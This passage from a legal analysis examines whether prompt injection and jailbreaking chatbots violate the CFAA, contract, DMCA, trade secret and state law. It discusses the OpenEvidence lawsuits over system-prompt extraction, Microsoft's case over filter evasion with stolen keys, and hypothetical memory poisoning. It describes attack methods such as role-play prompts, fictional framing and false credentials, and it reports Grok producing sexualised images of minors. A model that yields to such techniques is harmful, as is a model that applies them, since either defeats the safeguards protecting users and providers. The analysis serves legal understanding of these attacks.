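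OpenEvidence potentially had a third ground. Its lawyers sent Pathway a letter on 19 December 2024 demanding that it stop, and OpenEvidence alleges that Pathway tried to use the platform again afterwards. After *Power Ventures*, ignoring such a letter can be unauthorised access whatever the person types. But the latest dated attempt in the complaint was also on 19 December, and a court would want to know whether anyone at Pathway had read the letter before that attempt.

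In its complaint, OpenEvidence compares the dispute to one between soft drink makers. Buying a rival's drink and tasting it corresponds to testing a rival's chatbot with ordinary questions, which OpenEvidence accepts as normal. It likens prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises or impersonating a trusted supplier to get the recipe. The comparison works for the NPI allegation, which is about impersonation, but it works badly for the prompts, because someone who rings the company's customer helpline and asks for the recipe, even in a roundabout way, has not entered its premises.

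OpenEvidence's own account of the technology also makes it hard to describe the prompts as entry. According to the complaint, the software joins the user's text to the system prompt and feeds both to the model "as a single command", and a successful chatbot has to be able to respond to whatever a user types. A permission check between the user and the system prompt would have helped OpenEvidence's case, but the complaint does not describe one. The protections it lists against prompt injection are encryption of the company's code, a ban in the terms of use, the closing of offenders' accounts, and training the model not to give in. The training is not an access control, although closing an account is.

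In its complaint, OpenEvidence repeatedly calls the hidden text "system prompt code", perhaps because courts are used to protecting code. That label does not show that any code restricted access to the text. To illustrate the danger of prompt injection, OpenEvidence also describes a hypothetical user who tricks a shop's chatbot into handing over another customer's account data. That would be case E, in which the records belong to someone else. The prompts that OpenEvidence attributed to Mullie asked only for the chatbot's instructions.

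### Pathway's defence

In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the suit. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes one 15-minute chat on a public website, in which a licensed doctor asked questions and learned nothing secret. Its first argument against the CFAA claim relies on *hiQ*, the case about LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read. OpenEvidence lets the public use its chatbot without logging in, so in Pathway's view there was no gate for Mullie to get past. In answering the copyright claim, the brief likewise says that anybody could have typed the prompts without an account.

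This is a good answer to the theory that the prompts were themselves a break-in. If a visitor with no account may type the same words into the same kind of box, it is hard to see how typing them amounts to entering a closed area. But it does not fully answer the allegation about registration, because *hiQ* concerned pages open to everybody, whereas OpenEvidence kept its strongest model for registered professionals. Mullie's account gave him access to a model that the public could not use, even if he could have put the same questions to the weaker one.

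A member of the public, limited to two questions a week, would have needed a month to send the eight prompts quoted in the complaint. If the site counted anonymous visitors' questions with a cookie, Kerr would call this limit a speed bump. The registration form is different because applicants identify themselves on it. The complaint does not state whether the two versions share a system prompt, so it is unclear whether an anonymous visitor could have been seeking the same text.

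Pathway's second argument was that it had obtained nothing. The complaint quotes the prompts but leaves out the chatbot's replies. According to Pathway, the replies were variations on a message that the question was outside OpenEvidence's scope. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained at least parts of the system prompt, but only "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they suspect something but cannot yet show it.

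How much this argument matters depends on which of the two acts is the alleged offence. If registering with a false NPI made Mullie's access unauthorised from the start, any information he got from the computer could count, even an ordinary answer about a drug, and it would hardly matter that the prompts failed. If his account was valid and the prompts allegedly exceeded his access, OpenEvidence has to show that he obtained information he was not entitled to, and a refusal is not such information. The CFAA also punishes attempts, but OpenEvidence did not cite that provision.

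Pathway's brief calls the NPI "inaccurate" and "non-valid", though the complaint alleges that it belonged to a real person, and a judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true at this stage. Pathway says that Mullie has no NPI because he is licensed as a doctor in Canada, and that he otherwise registered under his own name and e-mail address. It also says that OpenEvidence's terms of use do not seem to require an NPI as proof that someone is a health professional.

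Those details make Mullie's position better than that of the applicant in case B, who took on a biologist's whole identity to join a programme that vets its members. If OpenEvidence was willing to admit Canadian doctors, Mullie lied about his number but belonged to the group the form was meant to admit. If it admitted only Americans with an NPI, he got in because of the false number. The complaint leaves this open, since it describes full access as reserved for "licensed medical professionals" without explaining what happens to doctors from abroad.

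The check may also be weak. OpenEvidence calls the NPI a credential and accuses Pathway of stealing it, but the American government publishes these numbers in a searchable public directory online. Knowing a doctor's NPI is therefore much weaker proof of identity than knowing the doctor's password. A court following Kerr would have to decide whether a form that accepts a publicly listed number authenticates users or only records who they claim to be. OpenEvidence could reply that using somebody else's number is still a lie about identity, and that a weak check on who may enter still counts as a check.

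Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of the same behaviour, alleging in its brief that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who is not a doctor, had opened a Pathway account as a credentialed physician. Pathway describes this as ordinary competitive research. An accusation of hypocrisy is not a defence to a CFAA claim, but it has some bearing on Kerr's theory that the meaning of unauthorised access depends on shared norms. If companies in this market routinely sign up for each other's products with made-up details, it is harder to argue that everyone understood such an account to be a break-in.

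The remaining argument was about the $5,000 loss that a private CFAA claim requires. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over that amount investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts. Pathway answered that the cost of blocking a competitor that has damaged nothing does not count as a loss.

### How the Pathway and Veracity cases ended

The Pathway case ended before the court decided any of these questions. In August 2025, Doximity, which OpenEvidence was already suing, announced that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit on 23 October without prejudice, which leaves a plaintiff free to sue again. OpenEvidence said it would be more efficient to pursue the same allegations in its other case.

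The suit against Veracity Health, filed in June 2025 in the Northern District of California, concerned model extraction, a different use of prompts. OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity had asked the chatbot more than 600 carefully chosen questions so that it could train an imitation on the answers. The law firm Steptoe notes that OpenEvidence made no trade secret claim against Veracity and focused on breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition. It suggests this may be because the chatbot shows its answers to every user, which makes them hard to call secret.

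A question asked for the purpose of extraction is not necessarily a jailbreak. Each of the 600 answers could be one that OpenEvidence would willingly give a doctor, in which case its complaint would be about what Veracity did with them afterwards. After *Van Buren*, that kind of complaint falls outside the CFAA's access offence. OpenEvidence also accused Veracity of gaining access improperly, in breach of the terms of service, which is a separate issue.

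The two companies told the court on 31 October 2025 that they had settled. Bloomberg Law reported the settlement in *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) but could not obtain the terms. The headline's term "prompt-hack" fits the allegations against Pathway better.

### The suit against Doximity

OpenEvidence sued Doximity in Massachusetts on 20 June 2025. Doximity runs a professional network for doctors and has its own chatbot. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*, the complaint accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to extract proprietary code. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, by the litigator Sarah Tishler, describes the alleged effort as more coordinated than the one at Pathway and attributes the impersonation to senior executives. They allegedly asked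 OpenEvidence's chatbot for its instructions, systematically repeated queries to collect questions and answers, and used misleading prompts to produce poor replies, which they showed to people in the pharmaceutical industry.

This case involved role-play in the strict sense. Steptoe reports that some prompts had the chatbot play a character who was allowed to answer questions about the chatbot's own rules. Other prompts attached a request for the system prompt to a medical question, as Mullie's had.

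In September, Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* quotes Doximity's accusation that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". According to Steptoe, Doximity argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret in its system prompt, and that the text could hardly be secret if people could seek it by asking a chatbot open to the public. Steptoe compares this second argument to the rule that a product's hardware is not a trade secret once anyone can buy the product and take it apart. Doximity also pointed out that OpenEvidence alleged only an attempt.

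The comparison with hardware is weaker because the chatbot refused to answer. A buyer who opens up a machine can see its parts, but a visitor who asks for a system prompt and is refused learns nothing about it. The argument that anyone could ask shows that asking was permitted, but not that the system prompt was public.

OpenEvidence did not contest the point. It filed an amended complaint that dropped the trade secret and copyright claims. Steptoe regrets this because the court then had no reason to decide whether prompt injection is an improper way of getting a secret. The main remaining claims were violation of the CFAA, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which is the claim that Doximity had benefited unfairly at OpenEvidence's expense.

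Doximity meanwhile accused OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*. Law360 reported that in November 2025 two of OpenEvidence's rivals told the judge that the company was using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

Judge Richard G. Stearns ruled in January 2026 that both sides' claims, including the CFAA claim, could proceed, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on coverage by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. Letting a claim proceed at this stage means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. OpenEvidence had alleged false identities as well as prompts, and a CFAA claim can survive on false identities alone, so the ruling does not show that the judge considered prompting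 to be unauthorised access.

The defendants later admitted in a court filing that they had "caused queries regarding a 'system prompt' to be submitted", as Steptoe found on the docket. The admission as quoted does not cover registering as somebody else or receiving the prompt's text. Doximity denied wrongdoing throughout.

In August, while the case was pending, the Ninth Circuit ruled on Perplexity's shopping assistant. Cooley took the decision as a sign that website operators may not be able to use anti-hacking statutes to keep out assistants that act for a user, though a claim for breach of the terms of service might still succeed. The decision did not bind a court in Massachusetts, and it would have helped Doximity little anyway, because OpenEvidence accused Doximity's own people, not its customers, of using the chatbot.

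Doximity and OpenEvidence reached a settlement in principle on 15 October 2026 and asked the court the next day to dismiss all their claims permanently. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, describes the dispute as one about corporate espionage and the impersonation of doctors, and does not treat prompting as central. The two companies were still exchanging evidence when they settled. 何 reports that OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important communications, after a dispute about the message history in an app it used. OpenEvidence may therefore have had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the strength of its CFAA claim.

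The settlement ended the best chance so far of a detailed judgment on prompts and the CFAA. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* had predicted in 2025 that the suit could test whether prompting a model can be computer fraud, and 何 wrote after the settlement that it might have set important legal boundaries on prompt injection. Even a full trial might not have produced a clear answer, because a jury that believed Doximity's staff had registered as other people could have found a violation without considering what they typed afterwards.

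### Microsoft and the stolen keys

The unauthorised entry was much plainer in a suit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft alleged that they had stolen API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. The group had built a program called de3u that let people make images with OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing any code. A second program sent their requests to Microsoft's computers with a stolen key. Microsoft accused the group of selling this access to others, with instructions for producing harmful images. In February 2025 it said that these images included sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

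The stolen keys make this case A, so Microsoft did not need a theory about filters to claim unauthorised access under the CFAA.

Microsoft screened the words of a request and the finished image, and its service could rewrite a prompt before the image model received it. Microsoft also alleged that de3u tried to prevent that rewriting and helped its users get past the screening. The group wrote software that imitated legitimate requests to Microsoft's computers and interfered with a step in the processing, which goes beyond telling the model a story.

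If a paying customer had used de3u with their own key, only the claim about the filters would have remained, and Microsoft would have faced the same objections as Kilovaty.

The court issued its first order while the case was still sealed, before the defendants knew about it, and Microsoft used the court's authority to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four of the people it held responsible, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement agencies in the United States and abroad. An order made without hearing from the other side carries little weight as a precedent on a disputed point of law. The case also involved stolen keys, so the court had ample reason to act without deciding whether evading a filter is unauthorised access.

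### OpenAI's accusation against The New York Times

The dispute that comes closest to being about prompting alone began with a copyright suit. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train their models. The Times attached to its complaint a hundred examples in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had reproduced long passages of its journalism almost word for word. In other examples, the user gave a reason for the request. One told ChatGPT that a paywall kept them from reading an article and asked it to type out the first paragraph, which it did.

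In February 2024, OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the suit, alleging that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, the person had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug with "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use, and often fed the model part of an article to get the rest. OpenAI did not allege in the motion that the person had used a stolen key or an account in someone else's name. The Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying.

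The accusation supported OpenAI's defence in the copyright case. If a model reproduces articles only after thousands of contrived attempts, OpenAI can argue that ordinary readers do not use it in place of a newspaper subscription. That argument depends on whether the prompts were typical, not on whether they were lawful. The word "hack" made the results sound atypical and the newspaper's conduct sound worse.

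The accusation against the Times would have been a little stronger as a claim of unauthorised access than one about most jailbreaks, because the model had memorised existing text. But the alleged deception consisted of breaking OpenAI's terms of use, and it is awkward to argue that the newspaper was not entitled to obtain its own work.

OpenAI's motion did not invoke the CFAA or ask for a remedy for the alleged hacking. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the secondary claims and allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. Since no one had asked him to decide whether the newspaper had hacked anything, he did not need to.

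## Contract, anti-circumvention, trade secret and damage claims

A company that cannot show unauthorised access may still have other claims against a jailbreaker. OpenEvidence, for instance, also pleaded breach of contract, theft of trade secrets and circumvention of copyright protections. These claims depend on different facts, and several apply much better to a request for a hidden system prompt than to a request for a scene in a novel.

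### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the simplest claim because the court doesn't have to decide whether a model's refusal is a barrier to access. The company must show that the user agreed to its terms and broke them, and that the breach caused the company a loss.

Five large American providers forbid jailbreaking in their terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails and gives "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection". The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, uses almost the same words. Microsoft (2025) tells users of its Copilot chatbot not to engage in "prompt-based manipulation". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", though they do not mention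 jailbreaks.

A trained refusal is plainly a safety mitigation, whether or not it is an access control. Someone who asks for malware, gets a refusal and comes back with a story about a fictional hacker has therefore probably broken OpenAI's terms. A contract claim is weaker against a novelist whose battle scene unintentionally draws more gore from the model than its developer wanted. Anthropic's clause requires intent, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not in itself mean they have violated the policy. Google leaves "adversarial prompting" undefined, so users have to guess how much rewording is allowed.

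Extracting a system prompt can also breach other clauses. OpenAI prohibits attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, a phrase that could cover a system prompt. Google prohibits reverse engineering its services to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, except where the law allows it.

A user's agreement to the terms is easy to prove if they ticked a box when opening an account. Google and Microsoft also treat use without an account as acceptance of their terms, but courts are more reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor never had to look at. Agreement is even harder to prove when another company has built its own product on the model. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of such products, but a shopper who types into a shop's chatbot may not know that Anthropic is involved. In that case, the shop's own terms would matter more.

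Providers' easiest remedy is to close the account. Anthropic may warn users or slow their access before suspending or terminating it. Google promises advance notice when reasonably possible. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company close an account without notice and, unless the law requires otherwise, without a refund.

Damages are harder to get. They compensate for a loss, and an unwanted scene in a novel may have cost the provider a few cents of computing that the user's subscription already covered. The provider could claim for staff time spent investigating, or for harm to its reputation if the user published the reply, but it would have to prove the amount and that the loss was foreseeable. A competitor that extracts a valuable system prompt may cause a larger loss that is easier to prove. Microsoft and SpaceXSI also require users to cover losses from a breach of their terms,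 although courts often read such promises as applying only when an outsider sues the company.

Even a successful contract claim may not produce a public ruling, because OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to private arbitration. Either side may still ask a court for an order to stop abuse of the service.

The terms also show that companies classify jailbreaks differently. Google lists them on a separate line from hacking, and another set of Microsoft rules similarly separates attempts to jailbreak an AI system from unauthorised access to secure systems. Anthropic puts jailbreaking in the same clause as getting round its login process. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* treats prompt injection as an attack on the security of its services. A company's classification cannot make a breach of its terms a crime. Google says that a user's permission lasts only as long as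 they comply with its terms, but the Justice Department's charging policy bars federal prosecutors from relying on such a clause.

Researchers face particular uncertainty. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and detail, and created specific complications for security research. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI make exceptions for testing they have authorised.

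### Circumventing a copyright protection

Congress passed Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, when film and record companies feared that people would break the encryption on digital copies. It forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. The standard example is the encryption on a DVD, which requires a key to unscramble. Circumventing means descrambling, decrypting, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the owner's authority.

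The section looks promising for an AI company because that definition includes the word "bypass". A company that wins its claim can also recover between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving actual loss.

Many websites carry a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored these files and copied its articles to train models. On 15 December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) dismissed the section 1201 claim. He held that robots.txt does not control access, comparing it to a "keep off the grass" sign, because a crawler can ignore the request and read the page without a key or special process. He also held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, which requires an action that disables or voids the measure,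 like decrypting a work or breaking into a computer.

Ziff Davis sought to amend its claim with more detail, alleging that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its own. Judge Stein refused the amendment as futile three days after the first ruling. His reasoning, reproduced by the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman, was that the file has no effect unless the crawler's maker chooses to obey it.

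An instruction in a system prompt resembles robots.txt in that both are text meant to direct a program's behaviour. But OpenAI controlled the crawler that ignored Ziff Davis's robots.txt, whereas a chatbot's user does not control the model. A user who gets a refusal cannot simply ignore it and has to find wording that produces a different reply. A trained refusal is therefore more of an obstacle than robots.txt. It still does not fit the statutory definition well, because the user needs no authorised information or process to get an answer and often only has to ask again.

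The case for treating filters as access controls is stronger because of a July 2026 decision from the same federal district in New York. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated programs off its results pages, partly by setting puzzles that people can solve more easily than software. Reddit, whose posts appear in those results, sued SerpApi for getting past SearchGuard and Perplexity for using SerpApi's tool. The defendants argued that a system cannot control access to text that any human visitor may read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge rejected this argument and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit residents but not other visitors.

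SerpApi allegedly got past SearchGuard by making its software look like a human visitor, partly by supplying false browser details. A user who poses as a nurse to get past a filter does something similar, so the decision gives AI companies a credible argument that deceiving an automated check can be circumvention. However, SearchGuard is designed to identify the kind of visitor, while most chatbot filters assess only the text. Like Stein's rulings, the decision came before trial, and the judge had to assume that Reddit's allegations were true.

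A larger obstacle is that section 1201 protects copyrighted works, and an ordinary jailbreak usually doesn't give access to any. The waiter's speech, for example, did not exist until the model wrote it. American copyright also requires a human author, so a speech written by a model may have no copyright owner. If OpenAI acquires any rights in a reply, its terms assign them to the user, so it would be accusing the user of circumventing protections to reach something the user owns.

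Google met this obstacle in its own suit against SerpApi in California. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that in July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims over search results that contained no copyrighted content, without allowing it to amend them. For results that did contain other people's copyrighted work, Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the owners' authority. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she dismissed the remaining claims on 9 November. Reddit had done better in New York because it described licence agreements that required Google to protect its content.

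These decisions suggest that a jailbreak might violate section 1201 if it gets a copyrighted work past a filter that operates with the copyright owner's authority. An example would be a newspaper that licenses its archive to an AI company on condition that the company filters out verbatim copies, and a user who uses a jailbreak to get a whole article past the filter. Without such a licence, the company's filter is unlikely to count as the newspaper's measure.

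System prompt extraction also involves a copyrighted work if the prompt is long and original enough, and the company that wrote it normally owns the copyright. Training a model not to reveal its instructions is a weak candidate for a protection measure under Section 1201, because it requires nothing like a key. An output filter that compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks any match would be a stronger candidate. Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools designed for circumvention, so someone who sold software for defeating such a filter could face a separate claim. Some AI researchers were worried enough about the section's possible reach to support a request for a copyright exemption in 2024.

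### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through means they know or should know are improper, or by using or disclosing it in certain circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The act expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it, from improper means.

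An ordinary jailbreak rarely involves a trade secret. Instructions for making a weapon may be dangerous, but the AI company did not invent them and gains no commercial advantage from keeping them secret. The exception is a jailbreak of a model that a company has trained on its own confidential documents and then opened to the public.

A system prompt is a better candidate for trade secret protection, although its value is disputable. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Grimmelmann describing system prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". That description may be unfair to a company that has spent months testing how a medical chatbot should weigh conflicting studies. A court would want to see the particular prompt, because much depends on what it contains.

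It is harder to settle whether asking for the system prompt is improper. In an article for Law Bulletin Media (2025), the lawyers Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge point out that people may take a machine apart to learn how it works but may not break in and steal the blueprints. They find it unclear which of these a prompt attack resembles. Questioning a chatbot and studying its replies seems closer to taking the machine apart. But the system prompt is a written document, and a user who obtains it word for word has not had to work anything out.

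The form of the request could matter. A user who falsely tells the chatbot that they are its developer has made a misrepresentation, which the statute lists as improper, but a user who asks the chatbot to play a character with no secrets has not lied. A court might also doubt that the statute covers lies told to a program, since nobody at the company believed them. False credentials are much stronger evidence of misrepresentation, because the company relied on them when it opened the account.

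Companies can point to their terms of use, but these may not change the outcome. Kenedy and Rutledge cite *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, where a California federal court held in 2012 that breaching a licence did not turn reverse engineering into improper means. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, think a future court might still find prompt injection improper, particularly if it directly violates the terms, because the federal act treats breach of a duty as improper. But the act refers to a duty of secrecy, and a user who promises not to attack a chatbot has not obviously promised to keep its instructions confidential.

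Older case law gives companies some support. In 1970 the Fifth Circuit heard a case against photographers who had flown over a chemical plant DuPont was building and photographed its layout. They had not trespassed, but the court held that aerial photography could be an improper means of obtaining a trade secret, because DuPont could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over an unfinished plant. An AI company could similarly argue that it can't reasonably be expected to make a model keep a secret perfectly, because nobody knows how. Goldman told Bloomberg Law that technology changes what counts as a reasonable precaution, since anyone can now view such a site on Google Earth. He expects courts to decide at some point that a model's maker did enough, even though a clever user got round its defences.

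The company must also show that its system prompt is still secret even though its own chatbot will reveal it. Gershenson and Pope compare system prompts to the source code of ordinary software, which can remain a trade secret after the program goes on sale because buyers cannot easily reconstruct it from the version they receive. Reconstruction is much easier with a chatbot, which is designed to give full and helpful answers. Protection should fail if any visitor can get the system prompt with one question, because the prompt is then readily available. The claim is much stronger if only one user succeeds after hundreds of attempts and the company fixes the weakness the next day, unless that user has published the text.

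Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that a ban on reverse engineering does not make easily available information a trade secret. A defendant could also cite OWASP's advice that a system prompt should not be considered a secret to argue that the builder took an unreasonable risk. Models sometimes output plausible but made-up instructions when a user asks for their system prompt, so the builder would have to show that the text the user received was genuine.

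### Damage to a computer

Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA separately criminalises damaging computers. The most relevant offence is the transmission offence that Boston's transit authority invoked in *MBTA v. Anderson*, which requires the sender to cause damage intentionally and without authorisation. It does not require unauthorised access, so it could in principle apply to a subscriber using their own account. Two lesser offences cover reckless and other damage, but only when the person had no authorisation to access the computer.

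A prompt travels over the internet and makes a computer do something, so it might well count as transmitted information or a command. Damage is harder to show, because the act defines it as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, and doesn't include confidentiality. An ordinary jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, the filter still works, and the next customer gets the same service. Extracting a system prompt also leaves it in place, even if a competitor now has a copy.

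A company could argue that the user impaired the system's integrity by making it behave in a way its developer had tried to prevent. In 2000, a federal court in Washington State accepted a similarly broad theory in *Shurgard v. Safeguard*, holding that copying a company's confidential files could damage their integrity even though nobody had altered them. Most later courts declined to follow that decision. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said the statutory terms "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, which makes the broad theory harder to defend.

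Damage differs from loss, which includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data, and some costs of a service interruption. If a provider's engineers spend a week investigating a jailbreak, their wages may count as loss. But the transmission offence requires damage, and paying those wages does not mean that an unchanged computer was damaged.

The position changes if a prompt's effects outlast the conversation. Suppose a company's assistant stores what it learns in a memory shared by all employees, and a user persuades it to record false safety limits for a machine. Colleagues who later ask about the machine will get wrong answers, and the company will have to find and remove the false entries. This impairs the company's data in the ordinary sense. Deleting files through an assistant would be an even clearer case, as would flooding a service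 with prompts designed to exhaust its capacity until other customers could not use it.

A jailbreak could also have a lasting effect by influencing a later model, because OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out. But the company chose to train on the conversation, and a user who only wanted an answer did not intend to change the model. A damage claim would be more plausible against a group that coordinated thousands of conversations to corrupt a future version. The speech defence that Siva Kumar and colleagues develop would also be weaker in that case, because the prosecution could identify an effect on the computer beyond the words of a reply.

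### State law and California's "without permission"

State laws can cover more conduct than the CFAA. California's matters most because many AI companies have their headquarters there. Its Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission" takes, copies or uses its data. The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly use computer services without permission.

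The definitions avoid some of the problems with Kilovaty's argument. California's definition of access includes instructing a computer and causing output from it, so a user who types a prompt has accessed the provider's computer, even without entering any new area. Its definition of data covers data in storage, in transit or on a display, which makes it easier to include text that the model has only just written. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the California offence does not require unauthorised access. A person with a valid login who takes or uses information without permission, as Van Buren did in Georgia, can therefore commit it.

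The dispute is therefore about permission. Since a 2010 ruling in the Power Ventures litigation, federal courts in California have often held that breaking terms of use is not enough by itself to show a lack of permission, but that overcoming a technical barrier can be. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Famous Birthdays, a website of celebrity biographies, accused the marketing site Passes of taking its data. In September 2025 a judge let the claim proceed because Famous Birthdays had alleged that Passes bypassed technical measures.

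An AI company could describe a filter as such a measure, and the argument has a reasonable chance under this statute. The argument is weaker for a trained refusal, because the company would have to present it as a technical barrier even though developers design it to respond to explanations. *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, decided under the same statute, would again help the novelist, but not someone who extracts a system prompt that the builder withholds from everyone. A company suing under section 502 must show some damage or loss, but not the $5,000 that the CFAA requires.

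Companies often plead the federal and California statutes together, as Amazon did against Perplexity, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Other states define their offences differently, so whether a jailbreak breaks state law could depend on the state.

### Liability for what the user does with the answer

The most serious liability usually comes from what a person does with the model's output, not from the jailbreak. Someone who sends ransomware to a hospital has intentionally damaged the hospital's computers under section 1030(a)(5), whether they wrote the program, bought it or tricked a chatbot into producing it. Because the victim is the hospital, it doesn't matter whether the AI company's filter was an access control. Similarly, a person who uses a chatbot's e-mails to cheat pensioners commits fraud even if the model wrote the e-mails without being tricked.

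Having a model's answer can have different legal consequences from using it. Having working malicious code on one's own computer is not generally a federal crime, although it may help to prove an attempt or a conspiracy. It is a federal crime to distribute bomb-making instructions with the intent that somebody use them for a violent crime, or knowing that the recipient intends to do so. A thriller writer who obtains the same instructions for a story lacks that intent, even if it was dangerous for the model to provide them.

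Sexual images of children are an exception, because producing or possessing them can itself be a crime. Federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and obscenity law can also cover drawings. A fictional frame is not a general defence. Anthropic's policy expressly prohibits sexualising minors in fiction or role-play, and both Anthropic and SpaceXSI report suspected abuse material to outside authorities. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish realistic AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent.

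Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that SpaceXSI's chatbot, Grok, created sexualised images of minors in response to users' prompts and published them on X, apparently in violation of the company's policy. Whether an image is illegal depends on what it shows and what the people involved knew and intended. A user who asked for the image directly could not argue in defence that they had not needed a jailbreak.

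The prompts can still be important evidence. A defendant who claims to have thought a program was harmless will struggle if the chat log shows 20 attempts to get past refusals in which the model called it malware. A log in which a novelist discusses chapters and characters may support an innocent explanation. If the defendant ran an open model at home with its refusals removed, the log may contain no refusals and there may be no provider whose terms they broke, but the offence against the hospital is the same.

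## How other countries define the offence

Other countries also punish unauthorised access to computers, but some statutes apply only to a person who overcame a security measure. Under those statutes, a prosecutor would first have to show that a refusal or a filter counts as a security measure. Where the law has no such requirement, the prosecution depends on what the provider consented to and what the user knew. The difference matters for case C, in which a registered user logs in properly and uses a fictional frame to get an answer that the developer meant to withhold.

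### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe drew up the main treaty on computer crime and opened it for signature in Budapest in 2001. Around 80 countries have joined, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan. Article 2 requires each of them to criminalise intentional access to "the whole or any part of a computer system without right". A country may narrow the offence by requiring that the person infringed a security measure or acted with dishonest intent, such as the intent to obtain data.

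The drafters left this choice open because governments disagreed. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), opponents of a broad offence pointed out that some intrusions create no danger and that hackers had sometimes exposed security weaknesses. The report is a non-binding guide to the treaty.

The report describes access as entering all or part of a computer system, including its stored data. It excludes "the mere sending of an e-mail message or file to that system". A prompt does more than an e-mail, because the model runs in response and sends something back. But the exclusion suggests that the drafters were thinking of entry rather than every message that reaches a computer. They also did not want to criminalise "legitimate and common activities inherent in the design of networks", and chatbots are designed to take typed instructions.

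A prosecutor could make a stronger argument from the phrase "without right". The report explains that it can refer to conduct without contractual authority, so a country with the broad offence could treat a provider's ban on jailbreaking as a limit on the user's right. Article 2 therefore does not clearly require any country to punish the user in case C, but it does not prevent one from doing so.

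### The European Union's "security measure"

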